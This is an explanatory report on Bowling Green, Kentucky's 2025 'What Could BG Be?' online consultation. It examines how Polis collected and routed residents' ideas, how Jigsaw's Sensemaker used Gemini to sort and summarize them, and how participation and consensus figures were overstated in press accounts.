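# "What Could BG Be?": Bowling Green, Kentucky's 2025 online consultation and Google Jigsaw's Sensemaker

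## What was "What Could BG Be?" and who ran it?

"What Could BG Be?" was an online public consultation about the future of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County. From February 14 to March 17, 2025, people submitted short, anonymous ideas for the area's next 25 years and voted "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on one another's ideas. The website ran on Polis, an open-source platform for gathering opinions from large groups. Sensemaker, a set of language-model tools from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the ideas by topic and summarized where people agreed and differed. In the public report, Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the organizers counted 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes over 33 days (the dates span 32). Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* gives the number of ideas as 3,940. The organizers wanted the results to inform BG 2050, a long-term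 planning initiative the county government had begun about a year earlier.

### The planning problem

BG 2050 grew out of a population forecast. Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026), the vision document that came out of the exercise, puts the county's population at around 150,000 at the end of 2025, up 11% since 2020, and cites a Bowling Green Area Chamber of Commerce projection of 233,000 by 2050. That increase of about 83,000 is larger than the current population of the city of Bowling Green, which is a little over 76,000.

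Organizers often describe this growth as adding "another Bowling Green," and some retellings have distorted the phrase. Jigsaw's guide for other communities, *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, has the county's population doubling over the period, while the Chamber's projection implies a rise of about 55%. Other versions put the 2050 population at about 225,000 (StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback*) or 240,000 (*AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning*, from the National Association of Counties). The Chamber's projection is consistent with past growth. By the county's account, it has grown 1.5% to 2% a year for decades, and 25 more years at those rates would take 150,000 people to between 218,000 and 246,000, though the trend may not last that long.

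Doug Gorman, a Republican, became Warren County's judge-executive, the elected head of its government, at the start of 2023. He says in nearly every interview that growth will happen either to the county or for it. He also complained about town halls, the usual way of asking residents what they want. In *How a Kentucky community is using AI to help people find common ground*, a PBS report of August 2025, he told Woodruff and Carlson that if he holds one, 23 people come and 20 of them are unhappy. In Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*, he says eight might turn up. Both figures are illustrations rather than attendance records, and the closest to a count is his remark to NACo that fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's in-person meetings and hearings.

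Gorman and Yasmin Green, Jigsaw's chief executive, blamed the format. In their Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Coastal elites talk AI. Middle America puts it to work*, they wrote that the few who come typically oppose a road or a development and rarely offer an alternative. Residents who spoke to Woodruff and Carlson had other reasons for staying away. Laura Torres, a homeowner, liked being able to answer before work or on a lunch break. Dore Hunt, a dairy farmer, had given up on planning and zoning meetings because the houses went up with or without her. A website solves Torres's problem, but no change of format can settle whether anyone acts on what residents say, which was Hunt's original grievance. Hunt did say that BG 2050 made her want to speak up again.

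### From a workshop to eight volunteer groups

Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI* traces BG 2050 to a coffee meeting that Laura Gilbert, a local business owner, arranged for Gorman, Sam Ford and others. Ford co-founded Innovation Engine (InnoEngine), a Bowling Green strategy consultancy. He also chairs the board of Kentucky to the World, so the article is a friendly account. The group considered "civic imagination," a workshop method from the University of Southern California. Participants make up stories about a future place, then work backward to the values behind the stories and the steps that might lead there. When the interviewer in Pashia's *What Could BG Be?* asked for a demonstration, Sangita Shresthova, who co-founded the university's Civic Imagination Project, began by putting a pirate from *Peter Pan*, Hermione from *Harry Potter* and a boy from a John Prine song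 into one adventure.

In the summer of 2023 Ford and Shresthova led a one-day workshop of this kind for about 40 leaders from local government and business. Ford told Pashia it was in 2022, which would put it before Gorman took office, but the county and the local press both say 2023. The workshop's main recommendation was to keep going, and Ford called a one-day workshop "step zero."

BG 2050 started in March 2024, by Ford's account, and Innovation Engine expanded it to around 100 people that summer. By the fall they were meeting monthly in eight "pillar" groups, on housing, public health, tourism, infrastructure, economic development, storytelling, quality of life and "talent development," which meant education from preschool onward. Each group had 10 to 20 volunteers, according to Kentucky to the World. The members, whom Ford described as school superintendents, universities and leaders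 from the public and private sectors, would write the recommendations to the county.

The idea of consulting the wider public came later. Ford told Pashia that at first the organizers "were not focused on how to bring this question to the greater public". Woodruff and Carlson reported that Gorman's early idea was for each of the 100 leaders to consult four or five people in their own circles, which would have reached perhaps 500 people.

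### Who launched the consultation, and who paid

Five organizations were involved in the consultation that replaced this idea. Warren County had commissioned BG 2050 and would receive its recommendations, and Gorman publicly backed the campaign. Innovation Engine ran the project locally, overseeing the website, organizing the outreach and producing the public report. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, sent Darshana Narayanan, one of its founding members, to manage the platform on site. Jigsaw supplied Sensemaker. Polygraph, a data visualization studio, used Sensemaker to categorize the ideas and built the interactive report from the results.

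Published accounts disagree about who launched the consultation. Jigsaw wrote that it did, "in partnership with InnoEngine." Google Cloud, which sells access to the Gemini models that Sensemaker uses, wrote in its customer story that "Warren County launched" it. The county credited Jigsaw, writing in the 2026 document that InnoEngine "supported Google Jigsaw in creating" the consultation. StateScoop, a news site covering state government technology, named county executives, with help from Jigsaw and Innovation Engine. The American Planning Association named the city in *Making Sense of Emerging Practice*.

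The launch press release, as printed in Beech Tree News' *What Could BG Be?*, names Ford as the person running the project, along with the county government and Shresthova, and doesn't mention Google or Jigsaw. WNKY's *What Could BG Be?*, a local television report based on the release, doesn't mention them either. Horowitz's *BG 2050* (2025), published in the Bowling Green Daily News three days after voting opened, explained Jigsaw's part, so residents who wanted to know could find out. But a resident who scanned a code on a poster after reading only the release would not have known that a Google unit was testing a product on the answers.

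Ford's own account explains most of the confusion. He told Pashia that a team from Jigsaw contacted his firm because they thought AI could turn public input into something decision-makers could use. Innovation Engine described BG 2050 to them, and they took it up as a pilot. Kentucky to the World gives the same account, except that the Polis team also made the approach, and calls the consultation the first public pilot of Jigsaw's tools. Woodruff and Carlson write that Jigsaw approached Gorman instead. In all three accounts, someone outside the county government made the first move. Only Government Technology, a trade magazine, reports that local leaders and Innovation Engine discovered the technology themselves. So the county and Innovation Engine founded BG 2050, Jigsaw was looking for somewhere to try its new tool, and Innovation Engine offered BG 2050 and ran the consultation. The case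 that the city government launched the project is weak, although the mayor, Todd Alcott, publicly supported it.

There is little on record about the consultation's funding. The clearest statement is in Vital City's *Mayor Mamdani, Here's What Mass Engagement Looks Like in Practice*, an essay by a member of the Polis team, who wrote that the team came to Bowling Green "with funding and support from Google." The essay gets the consultation's date and length wrong (it gives March 2024 and three weeks), but its author was in a position to know who was paying. Neither the essay, Jigsaw's guide nor Google Cloud's customer story gives a sum. It is less clear who paid Innovation Engine and Polygraph. In one passage of its guide, Jigsaw describes choosing a platform, a local organizer and a developer as its partners, and names the Computational Democracy Project, Innovation Engine and Polygraph. In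 another, Innovation Engine chooses Polis and brings in Polygraph. The first passage is consistent with Google having paid for all three, but it is not evidence that it did.

### The 2018 civic assembly

Bowling Green had held a similar consultation before, at about a quarter of the size. In 2018 Ford, then a journalism fellow at Columbia University who lived in Bowling Green, and Joe Imel of the Daily News came up with the Bowling Green Civic Assembly (Sergent, 2018, *First-ever civic assembly gives residents chance to be heard*). The newspaper ran it with the American Assembly, a public policy institute at Columbia. For a week in February, readers used Polis on the paper's website to submit statements and vote on them. The results set the agenda for a public meeting with local officials on February 22, and a workshop the next day brought participants together with civic groups working on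 the same issues. The institute's Civic Assembly page lists over 2,000 participants, over 600 statements and nearly a quarter of a million votes.

*Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*, a later account by The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, describes a town "ravaged and divided" by national "hot button issues", where politicians were trying to sow discord. Sergent's launch-day article is less dramatic, opening with traffic on Scottsville Road, encroaching development and a shortage of affordable housing.

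Much of the 2018 effort carried over to 2025. Ford and Imel were involved both times, and by 2025 Imel was publisher of the Daily News, which again provided the publicity. Polis again collected the votes. Even Narayanan had a connection, having been on the program at Fearless Cities for a session about the Bowling Green experiment. The main differences came after the voting. The 2018 results went to a public meeting within two weeks, whereas the 2025 results went to the pillar groups, who had most of a year to work through them. There was also far more to read in 2025. Ford told StateScoop that success had been part of the difficulty in earlier exercises of this sort, because a large response was so daunting to make sense of. Sensemaker was used to help with that. It did not bring people to the website, since a Polis vote without it had drawn 2,000 people in a week.

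### Getting people to take part

Much of the campaign for the online survey took place offline. On Monday, February 17, the Daily News published a 12-page edition of fiction set in 2050, in which a sinkhole had swallowed Western Kentucky University's basketball arena. Student journalists from Bowling Green High School wrote six of the pieces. Horowitz gives the print run as 20,000. Ford remembered volunteers, including the mayor, going out between four and five in the morning to throw about 15,000 copies onto porches. Others wore sandwich boards and handed out the paper, and two radio hosts read the "news" of 2050 on air.

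The invitation went to adults who live, work, play or stay in the wider region, not only to county residents. Local businesses and individuals formed a temporary agency, "The Creative Dept.," to build the campaign. Shops and employers could get free posters and table cards with QR codes, and public recognition as community partners if they used them. The public library promoted the consultation at its branches and mobile library. Innovation Engine also signed up "listening partners," organizations that promised to take account of the results whether or not they were involved in BG 2050.

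Much of the effort went toward people who seldom come to public meetings. Bowling Green has a large refugee population, and pupils in the county's public schools speak more than 100 languages. Horowitz reported that the organizers translated the Polis interface into the nine languages most common in the county's 911 calls. Jigsaw describes outreach in churches and mosques, one-to-one conversations, and multilingual material distributed across the county and surrounding rural areas. The fullest description, in Vital City, includes volunteers with iPads at soup kitchens, rural diners and flea markets, and conversations with Afghan Uber drivers, farmers at an agricultural gala, Burmese and Bosnian refugees, and people waiting in line at the motor vehicle office. A county representative gave NACo the same list in almost the same words, so the two should count as one account.

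None of these sources shows how many people each effort brought in. The website did not ask for demographic information, which made it difficult to tell who was missing, as Narayanan admitted in a second *BG 2050* article by Horowitz (2025). The organizers therefore could not check whether their efforts had reached the groups that such exercises usually miss. By March 7, ten days before the close, the consultation had drawn more than 4,700 people and 500,000 votes, so about two-fifths of the participants and half of the votes came after that. The organizers stopped taking new ideas on March 10 and spent the last week asking for votes on the ideas they had.

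In April 2025, officials presented the public report, with the ideas sorted into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, and Innovation Engine put the full data set online. The partners soon promoted the consultation as the largest town hall in American history. Ford defended that claim to Pashia by saying he had seen nothing to disprove it, and Shresthova added that it was "contested." Under the report's more modest plan, BG 2050's volunteers would use the ideas to write recommendations for the county and deliver them in late 2025.

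## How were residents' ideas collected, screened and summarized?

The idea "Improve and beautify Old Louisville Road" finished the consultation with 58 agree votes and no disagree votes, according to *What Could BG Be? Opinions abound* (Swietek, 2025) in the Bowling Green Daily News. Before local leaders saw that result, moderators had to approve the idea, a formula had to select it to be shown to voters, and a language model had to assign it to a topic.

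### Submitting and screening

Polis limited each idea to 140 characters, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Participants*. Residents could add stand-alone ideas but could not reply to other people's. Polis records an "agree" vote for whoever submits an idea, on the assumption that they support it, so one of the 58 votes for Old Louisville Road was probably automatic. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis consultations, found that for about 18% of the ideas that could be tested, the submitter's other votes suggested that they disagreed with their own idea.

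Some of the ideas came from the pillar groups rather than the public campaign. The groups had tried out the tools in late 2024, and Horowitz reported that the website opened with statements from that trial, so early visitors were voting partly on ideas from the volunteers who would later write the recommendations. Horowitz doesn't say how many of these statements there were (the median organizer in Gelauff's collection prepared 23).

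Residents could also write in languages other than English, and Google Translate translated their ideas for other visitors as they came in. According to Jigsaw's guide, Sensemaker was built and tested for English. Neither the guide nor Horowitz explains how the organizers prepared ideas in other languages for Sensemaker.

Ford told Horowitz that volunteer moderators screened new ideas, mainly to filter out repeats and personal information, and that Innovation Engine confirmed their decisions. Polis lets organizers either hold each idea until a moderator approves it or publish ideas immediately and remove some later. Horowitz's description fits the first option better but doesn't establish which one Bowling Green used. Either way, participants don't learn whether a moderator accepted their idea.

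The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* generally advises moderators to be strict about repetition. If they have already accepted "We need better traffic management," they should reject "Traffic management has been really bad." They should also split any statement that contains two ideas, because nobody can tell which one a voter agreed with.

Horowitz reported that people had submitted about 5,500 ideas by March 7 and that nearly 3,500 were left after moderation. Screening had therefore removed more than a third, which is not unusual for Polis. In the 64 consultations that Gelauff classes as open-ended, organizers approved 39% of participants' ideas, rejected 45% and never ruled on the rest.

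The 3,940 "unique ideas" that Google and others cite are almost certainly the published ideas rather than all those submitted. Compared with Horowitz's figures, the number is too low for total submissions and about right for published ideas, given that submissions stayed open for three more days.

Lukensmeyer (2026) writes in *Democracy in Practice* that residents submitted 2,000 ideas and that AI then "identified" 3,940 "unique concepts" in them. This account and Horowitz's figures can't both be right.

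Because moderators were supposed to screen out repeats, the number of ideas on a subject is a poor measure of demand for it. If 50 people had asked for the same concert hall, the moderators' job was to keep one of the 50 requests. In Google Cloud's customer story, Gorman pointed to the 330 ideas for entertainment venues and activities, more than for any other subject, as data that could transform how the county sets priorities. That count reflects how many different suggestions people made about entertainment, but the votes are better evidence of how many people wanted more of it.

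### Which card comes next

Polis showed visitors the ideas one at a time, each on a card. Visitors could stop voting whenever they liked, but the software selected which idea they saw next. The average participant cast about 131 votes, so most people saw only a small fraction of the ideas.

It does so by a weighted lottery. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists the considerations in plain language, and Gelauff worked out the formula from the source code. For each idea, Polis multiplies three numbers:

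- the share of voters who did not pass on it
- the share who agreed with it
- one plus its "extremity," which is its distance from the center of a two-dimensional map of opinion and is larger for ideas that divide people

Polis then multiplies the result by a bonus for newness, which starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen, and squares the product. The higher the final score, the more likely the idea is to be the next card. So that new ideas don't start at zero, Polis adds one to the number of agrees (or passes) and two to the total before calculating each share.

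This formula strongly favors ideas that people agree with. If two ideas have the same extremity and ten votes each, all agrees for one and all disagrees for the other, their adjusted agree shares are 11/12 and 1/12. The formula squares that ratio of 11, so the first idea is 121 times as likely to come up next. With 30 votes each, it is 961 times as likely. Passes make an idea less likely to appear both by raising its pass share and by lowering its agree share, and Gelauff notes that a few early passes can keep an idea from being shown for a long time. That is useful when the idea is gibberish, but voters may also pass on a good idea because it is technical.

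New ideas got a priority bonus that had almost disappeared by the time they had 30 votes. Narayanan told Horowitz that newness was the top factor in an idea's priority, which is a fair description of its first dozen or so votes, but ideas in Bowling Green drew about 260 votes on average.

This is how Polis was meant to work, but Gelauff found that from March 2025 to July 2026 a bug gave every idea the same chance of coming up in the lottery. The consultation closed on March 17, 2025. Gelauff doesn't give the day the bug began, and it isn't known when, or whether, the faulty version reached the Bowling Green site. It could have affected anywhere from none of the votes, if it arrived after the consultation closed, to well over half, if it arrived at the beginning of March.

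It is also unclear whether the bug would have done harm. Choosing ideas uniformly at random gives unpopular ones a fairer chance of being shown than the intended formula does, though it also removes the formula's help for ideas submitted late. An idea's own agreement rate shouldn't depend much on how often voters see it, but the number of votes each idea collected would change, and so would the overall share of votes that were "agree."

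The episode weakens a common argument for Polis. In People Powered's *Transparency and explainability*, Polis founder Colin Megill says that because the project controls the code, "We will know exactly what gets recommended." Gelauff could find the bug because the code was open, but the bug lasted 16 months.

### From ideas to summaries

After voting closed, Polygraph ran the ideas and votes through Sensemaker. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* includes prices from April 2025, so it probably describes a version close to the one Polygraph used.

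The software first prompts Gemini to read the ideas and propose topics and subtopics, unless the user supplies a list. Before the results came in, Jigsaw's managing director, Scott Carpenter, told Horowitz that the AI would sort findings by BG 2050's eight pillars. The public report has 12 topics instead, including "Food & Agriculture" and "Equity & Inclusion."

Gemini then assigns the ideas, in batches, to one or more topics and subtopics each. The software requires Gemini's answers to follow a fixed format and retries failed assignments. An idea about Old Louisville Road could reasonably go under "Roads & Traffic" or "Community Pride & Image," and the tool allows both. The public report seems to have made little use of this option. The counts on its topic map add up to 3,948, only eight more than the number of ideas, so nearly every idea must appear in just one place. As a result, the report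 has 21 ideas under "Homelessness" in the housing topic and another 59 under "Homelessness & Social Services" in public safety. A volunteer on the housing group who opened only the housing topic would have missed those 59.

Next, Gemini identifies up to five themes in each subtopic and writes a short description of each theme, using the text of the ideas but not the votes. The limit is five whether a subtopic has five ideas, like "Public Health & Safety," or 330, like "Entertainment Venues & Activities," so a distinctive suggestion is much more likely to be left out of the themes in the larger subtopic.

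Sensemaker next uses the votes to find "common ground" and "differences of opinion." It discards ideas with fewer than 20 votes and uses ordinary arithmetic to select those with the clearest agreement or division. Gemini then summarizes the selected ideas, with citations so that readers can check the originals.

Jigsaw's documentation doesn't give the cutoffs, but a user, nishio, lists them in *SensemakerにYouTubeの高評価だけ入れたらどうなる?* (roughly, "What happens if you put only YouTube likes into Sensemaker?"), notes from going through the code with an AI model's help. Common ground requires at least 70% agreement, while a difference of opinion requires the agree and disagree rates both to be between 40% and 60%. These numbers come from excerpts of the code, though perhaps from a slightly later version than Polygraph's.

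If these cutoffs applied in spring 2025, many ideas fell into neither category. An idea with 65% agreement and 35% disagreement, for example, has too little agreement to be common ground but too much to be a difference of opinion. Counting passes can also change an idea's category. Swietek reports how many people agreed and disagreed with the Old Louisville Road idea, but not how many passed. If 40 people had passed, its agreement rate would be 100% without them and 59% with them, which is below the cutoff for common ground.

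The 20-vote minimum is also low. An idea qualifies with 75% agreement if 15 of 20 voters agree, but even if those voters were chosen at random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Swietek's list of ideas with no disagree votes includes one with 28 agree votes and another with 29, out of 7,890 participants.

Sensemaker writes the overview last, using the themes of the subtopics and a summary of each topic that readers don't see. Jigsaw notes that the overview does not draw on the common-ground and differences sections. The first highlight at the top of the public report describes "strong support" for expanding arts and culture. If Polygraph used the standard method, that phrase may reflect how often and how warmly residents proposed such things, rather than how people voted on them. Support in the votes may well have been strong, but the phrase is not good evidence of it.

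Jigsaw has since replaced most of this method. Its code page now describes tools that interview people through surveys, extract quotations and use "simulated juries" of AI models to predict which statements would win broad agreement. The Bowling Green consultation used none of these techniques, and Jigsaw no longer actively maintains the code.

### What AI wrote and what people wrote

Polygraph's report marks AI-written summaries with an asterisk. Going by the asterisks, AI wrote the 12 short paragraphs of highlights, one for each topic, and sorted the ideas on the topic map. People at Innovation Engine and Polygraph were responsible for the rest, including the design and the framing text.

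It is harder to tell whether people or software produced the lists of ideas that people "agreed on." Jigsaw's guide credits "Google AI" with highlighting the ideas with the most agreement and those with mixed opinion, but the documented method identifies them from vote counts. The report also has a section on things the organizers "heard about a lot," with headings such as "Alleviating Traffic on Scottsville Rd." and "Connecting Downtown to the Riverfront." These headings are not among Sensemaker's 70 subtopics, which suggests that a person chose them. Google Cloud also mentions a series of more detailed reports for the BG 2050 volunteers, and the division of labor in those may have been different.

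### What a vote total can hide

Besides counting votes, Polis places everyone who has voted at least seven times into opinion groups with others who voted alike. Narayanan told Horowitz that the algorithm would then pick out views that had support across the groups.

The public report lists each idea with its topic, number of votes and agreement rate, but does not mention opinion groups. Sensemaker could have used them, since it accepts either overall vote totals or separate counts for each group, according to Jigsaw's July 2025 instructions.

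An overall agreement rate can hide large differences between opinion groups. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two ideas, with 800 people in one opinion group and 200 in another. The first idea gets agreement from 80% of each group, and the second from 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller. Both ideas have 800 agree votes, or 80%, so both count as common ground, even though four-fifths of the smaller group did not support the second. A planner would want to know this if the smaller group were, say, people who live next to a proposed development. Polis has a measure meant to catch such cases, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents as a counter to "tyranny of the majority." It estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with an idea, and favors ideas that are likely to get agreement in every group.

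Opinion groups also have problems. Polis always reports between two and five, and its grouping depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it changed in 42 of 112 consultations. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, object that Polis looks for agreement across only one fixed division of the participants, when there are many ways to divide them. A statement might unite Polis's groups and still split renters from homeowners. Bowling Green could not have checked for that split, because the website collected no demographic information. Even so, the volunteers would have learned more about who disagreed from imperfect groups than they did from a single percentage.

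### How reliable are the summaries?

Most of the evidence on Sensemaker's reliability comes from Jigsaw. Its staff checked the summaries for hallucinations (claims with no basis in the ideas) by hand and with other AI models. They also used a standard statistic to test whether ideas were more similar within categories than between them. When they ran the tool repeatedly, it put ideas in the same topics about 90% of the time. At that rate, a second run on Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas would put roughly 400 of them in different topics.

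These checks are reasonable, but they leave a lot out. A model can put an idea in the same wrong category every time, so consistent results aren't necessarily accurate. The documentation describes the hallucination tests but gives no error rate, though Jigsaw promises to publish performance results. It also doesn't include a comparison with people sorting the same ideas, or a measure of how often summaries omit something important. Jigsaw put the cost at less than $1 for about 1,000 statements on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would come to around $4 for Bowling Green, not counting anyone's time.

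Outside assessments offer less evidence. Lukensmeyer, who has spent decades organizing public deliberation, praises the AI for capturing nuance, such as the theme that Bowling Green should build its own identity and not try to be Nashville. Lukensmeyer thinks a generic tool would have missed this theme and may be right, but the essay doesn't compare Sensemaker with one. The theme is also missing from the public report's highlights, which mention only preserving the city's character, while the report's list of places to learn from includes four Nashville venues.

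Gelauff cites a more rigorous test, a 2024 randomized trial by Venkat with a nationally representative sample. Participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, than by the one from Polis. The trial did not involve Sensemaker, but it suggests that how a tool selects opinions affects whether people feel represented by the summary.

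BG 2050's volunteers were about to base recommendations on the public report, but the organizers warned in it that "conclusions should be verified before use for decision making." Innovation Engine published the full data set, which made checking possible. Looking up the votes on an idea that a summary cites is easy. But Jigsaw describes citations only for common ground and differences of opinion, not for the themes or the overview. To find out what the entertainment summary left out, a volunteer would have to read all 330 ideas, which Sensemaker was supposed to make unnecessary.

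## Who took part, and how much did they agree?

The organizers counted 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 votes per person. The site had 3,940 ideas, so the average participant voted on about 3% of them, and the average idea received about 263 votes. Most participants only voted. About 2,000, or one in four, submitted ideas, according to MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI to find out what residents want* (2025). Lukensmeyer's statement that residents submitted 2,000 ideas probably confuses the number of people who submitted ideas with the number of ideas.

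### How heavily people voted

These are high numbers for Polis. Across the 119 consultations that Gelauff studied, the medians were 332 participants, 32.5 votes per participant and 79 votes per idea. The highest average was 131.4 votes per participant, almost exactly Bowling Green's figure. Gelauff doesn't name that consultation, so it may or may not be Bowling Green's.

The typical participant probably cast far fewer votes than the average of 131. In Gelauff's data, half of all participants cast 28 votes or fewer in their first session, while a tenth cast at least 136. If voting in Bowling Green was similarly uneven, a small group cast many of the votes. For example, if 10% of participants had cast 650 votes each, they would have cast half of all the votes, and everyone else would have averaged about 74. Agreement rates are percentages of votes, so people who voted on hundreds of ideas influenced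 the results much more than people who stopped after a dozen.

Voting also sped up sharply at the end. On March 6, Ford told Horowitz that the site had gained about 125,000 votes in the past week, or 18,000 a day. Over the last ten days it gained about half a million more, or 50,000 a day. The most likely explanation is that the organizers were by then asking for votes above all else, but the totals don't show whether most of the extra votes came from newcomers or from earlier participants who returned.

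The 7,890 is an approximate count of people because Polis identifies participants by a browser cookie. Gelauff notes that someone who clears their cookies can count more than once. Gorman told NACo that the project took library iPads to areas with less access to technology, but several people sharing an iPad could count as one participant unless someone reset it between users.

### One in ten of whom?

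Gorman and Green wrote in the Washington Examiner that "one in 10 residents joined in." Woodruff and Carlson also put the share at about 10% of Bowling Green residents, as did Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning*. That figure is correct only as a share of the city's population, since 7,890 is 10.4% of 76,000. But the organizers had invited anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the area, and the plan was for the whole county, which has 150,000 people. Participation was about 5% of that number. Only adults were invited, so a fairer figure might be 7%, assuming about three-quarters of the county's residents are adults. Google Cloud was more careful, describing participation as "equivalent to" one in ten city residents.

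Even these lower figures are accurate only if every participant lived in the county. The website stored no demographic data, although Polygraph's report calls the participants "local residents" and Jigsaw's guide calls them "Bowling Green residents." Some were probably commuters from neighboring counties, whom the organizers had also invited.

Turnout was still high by local standards. The 2018 civic assembly drew 2,000 people from a city of 65,000, or 3%, which The Computational Democracy Project considered a very high rate. The 2025 figure was 10%, also measured against the city's population alone.

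### "The largest town hall"

Jigsaw calls the consultation "the largest town hall in United States history." Gorman told Woodruff and Carlson much the same, and the Warren County Planning Commission repeated the claim a year later in its *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). In the Washington Examiner, Gorman and Green limited the claim to "digital" town halls, and Google Cloud limited it further, to "one of the largest." None of them defines a town hall or says which event was second largest.

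The claim is wrong if a town hall can be any online event with public questions and votes. By the White House's count, more than 90,000 people submitted questions for an online town hall with President Obama in March 2009, and participants cast about 3.6 million votes on them. If a town hall has to let people answer one another, "What Could BG Be?" wasn't one, because participants could not reply to each other's ideas. It may be the largest online consultation by an American city or county, but the organizations making the claim offer no comparison to show this.

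Narayanan told Horowitz, more modestly, that it was among the most engaged-with projects in Polis's history. Gelauff's figures support this, at least for votes per participant. In 2018, Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement, ran the Polis consultation with the most participants in Gelauff's collection. It had 33,547, more than four times as many as Bowling Green.

The usual comparison with town halls also omits how much time people spent. The typical participant in Gelauff's study cast 28 votes in about four minutes. At that pace, 131 votes would take just under 20 minutes, while a county meeting can last a whole evening.

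### What residents proposed

Adding up the subtopics on Polygraph's map gives these totals for the 12 topics, which include a few ideas that appear twice:

| Topic | Ideas | Largest subtopic |
|---|---|---|
| Arts & Culture | 644 | Entertainment Venues & Activities (330) |
| Infrastructure & Transportation | 574 | Roads & Traffic (209) |
| Economic Development | 499 | Business Diversification & Support (189) |
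| Community Identity | 479 | Community Pride & Image (237) |
| Public Safety & Services | 370 | Regulations & Ordinances (103) |
| Environment & Sustainability | 325 | Parks & Green Spaces (124) |
| Housing | 283 | Affordability & Subsidized Housing (100) |
| Education | 272 | K-12 Education (153) |
| Food & Agriculture | 188 | Restaurant Variety (77) |
| Equity & Inclusion | 159 | Cultural Diversity; Immigrant & Refugee Integration (32 each) |
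| Healthcare | 153 | Healthcare Facilities (35) |
| Other | 2 | International Relations (2) |

The Bowling Green Daily News editorial *'What Could BG Be' was valuable exercise* lists Community Identity as one of the three largest topics, but Economic Development had 20 more ideas.

Healthcare is the smallest topic apart from "Other," but it included one of the most popular ideas, which was to bring more medical specialists to the area so that residents wouldn't have to travel to Nashville. StateScoop lists it among the nearly unanimous ideas, along with preserving historic buildings and using existing retail space before building more. More shops and restaurants on the city's north side also had broad support, according to MIT Technology Review. When Narayanan gave Horowitz some early results in March, the high-consensus ideas included supporting farmers, replacing trees lost to tornadoes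 and storms, having fewer vape shops, and modeling the riverfront on those of Owensboro and Cincinnati.

The contested ideas included legalizing recreational marijuana, adding sexual orientation and gender identity to the city's nondiscrimination rules, and providing more options for private education. Ford told Horowitz that the nondiscrimination proposal, which Kentuckians call a fairness ordinance, was a common subject of submissions. All three ideas are disputed nationally, while most of the popular ideas concern local places and services. Gizmodo overlooked these disagreements when it wrote that residents "agree on almost everything."

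Some ideas had no disagree votes, but few people had voted on them. The five Swietek listed in the Daily News had between 28 and 58 agree votes each, far below the 263 votes the average idea received. It's easier for an idea to stay unanimous when few people vote on it. Suppose 5% of voters would disagree with an idea. If 28 voters chosen at random give an opinion, there is a 24% chance that none of them disagrees. With 58 voters the chance is 5%, and with 263 it is about one in 700,000. The unanimous ideas may well have been popular, but they weren't necessarily more popular than an idea with 250 agree votes and 13 disagree votes.

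### What does "80% agreement" mean?

The consultation's best-known result is that 2,370 of the 3,940 ideas, or 60%, had over 80% agreement. Gorman and Green described this as "near-universal support" for over half the ideas. That is an exaggeration, since an idea can exceed 80% agreement with almost one voter in five against it.

The figure also depends on how the organizers treated passes. Suppose 200 people respond to an idea, and 140 agree, 20 disagree and 40 pass. Agreement is 70% if passes count as votes (140 of 200) and 87.5% if they don't (140 of 160), so the idea reaches the 80% mark only if passes are excluded.

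It isn't clear which rule the organizers used. The public report lets readers filter ideas by "Agreement Rate" but doesn't define the term. The Computational Democracy Project's *Votes* describes a pass as a kind of vote in Polis. The project's formula for agreement within an opinion group divides agrees by all votes, which would give 70%. Sensemaker can either count passes or leave them out. The code excerpts in nishio's notes show a setting called "includePasses," but not whether it is on by default or how Polygraph set it.

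We can make a rough guess from Gelauff's data. In that collection, 17% of the votes on participants' statements were disagreements, and the median participant passed about 10% of the time, so a typical statement might get 73% agrees, 17% disagrees and 10% passes. Its agreement rate would be 73% if passes are counted and 81% if they aren't. If the organizers left passes out, it's not surprising that more than half of Bowling Green's ideas were above 80%, because an ordinary Polis statement would be too. If they included passes, Bowling Green's voters were unusually agreeable. The first explanation seems more likely, but confirming it would require recalculating the rates from the published votes.

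Leaving passes out is reasonable, since a person who passes may know nothing about the subject. But it can make an idea look like a consensus when most people were unsure about it. For example, an idea with 45 agrees, 5 disagrees and 150 passes would have a 90% agreement rate.

### Agreement without a price

Most statements on Polis draw more agreement than disagreement, even in consultations on much more divisive subjects than a county's future. Gelauff found that this was true of 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author. The share was 84% for statements written by participants and 70% for those the organizers had prepared before opening. Drawing more agreement than disagreement is an easier test than 80% agreement, since a statement with 51 agrees and 49 disagrees would pass, so these figures don't show that Bowling Green's result was ordinary.

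The question in Bowling Green also made agreement easy. It asked what people would like to see over 25 years, and an idea of 140 characters has little room for costs or drawbacks. One of the unanimous ideas was affordable housing for young people, so they could build a future as past generations had. If it had named a site, a number of apartments and a tax to pay for them, some of the 29 people who agreed might not have.

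Participants never had to choose between ideas, so they could also support ones that conflict. Laura Torres told Woodruff and Carlson that the area needs more affordable housing, while Dore Hunt worried about new developments taking over farmland. Each could have voted both for more housing and for protecting farms. Woodruff acknowledged that some of the priorities were in tension, but the agreement rates don't show what people would give up for more housing or for protected farmland.

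Agreement rates also don't measure how much people care. An idea that 90% of voters like a little will rank above one that 80% want badly. Gorman told Swietek that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback, and he described it to Google Cloud as "one clear priority." It may be a priority, but 2,370 ideas had over 80% agreement, so that figure alone doesn't distinguish it from the others. A county that can afford only ten large projects would need to ask people to rank the options or divide a budget among them.

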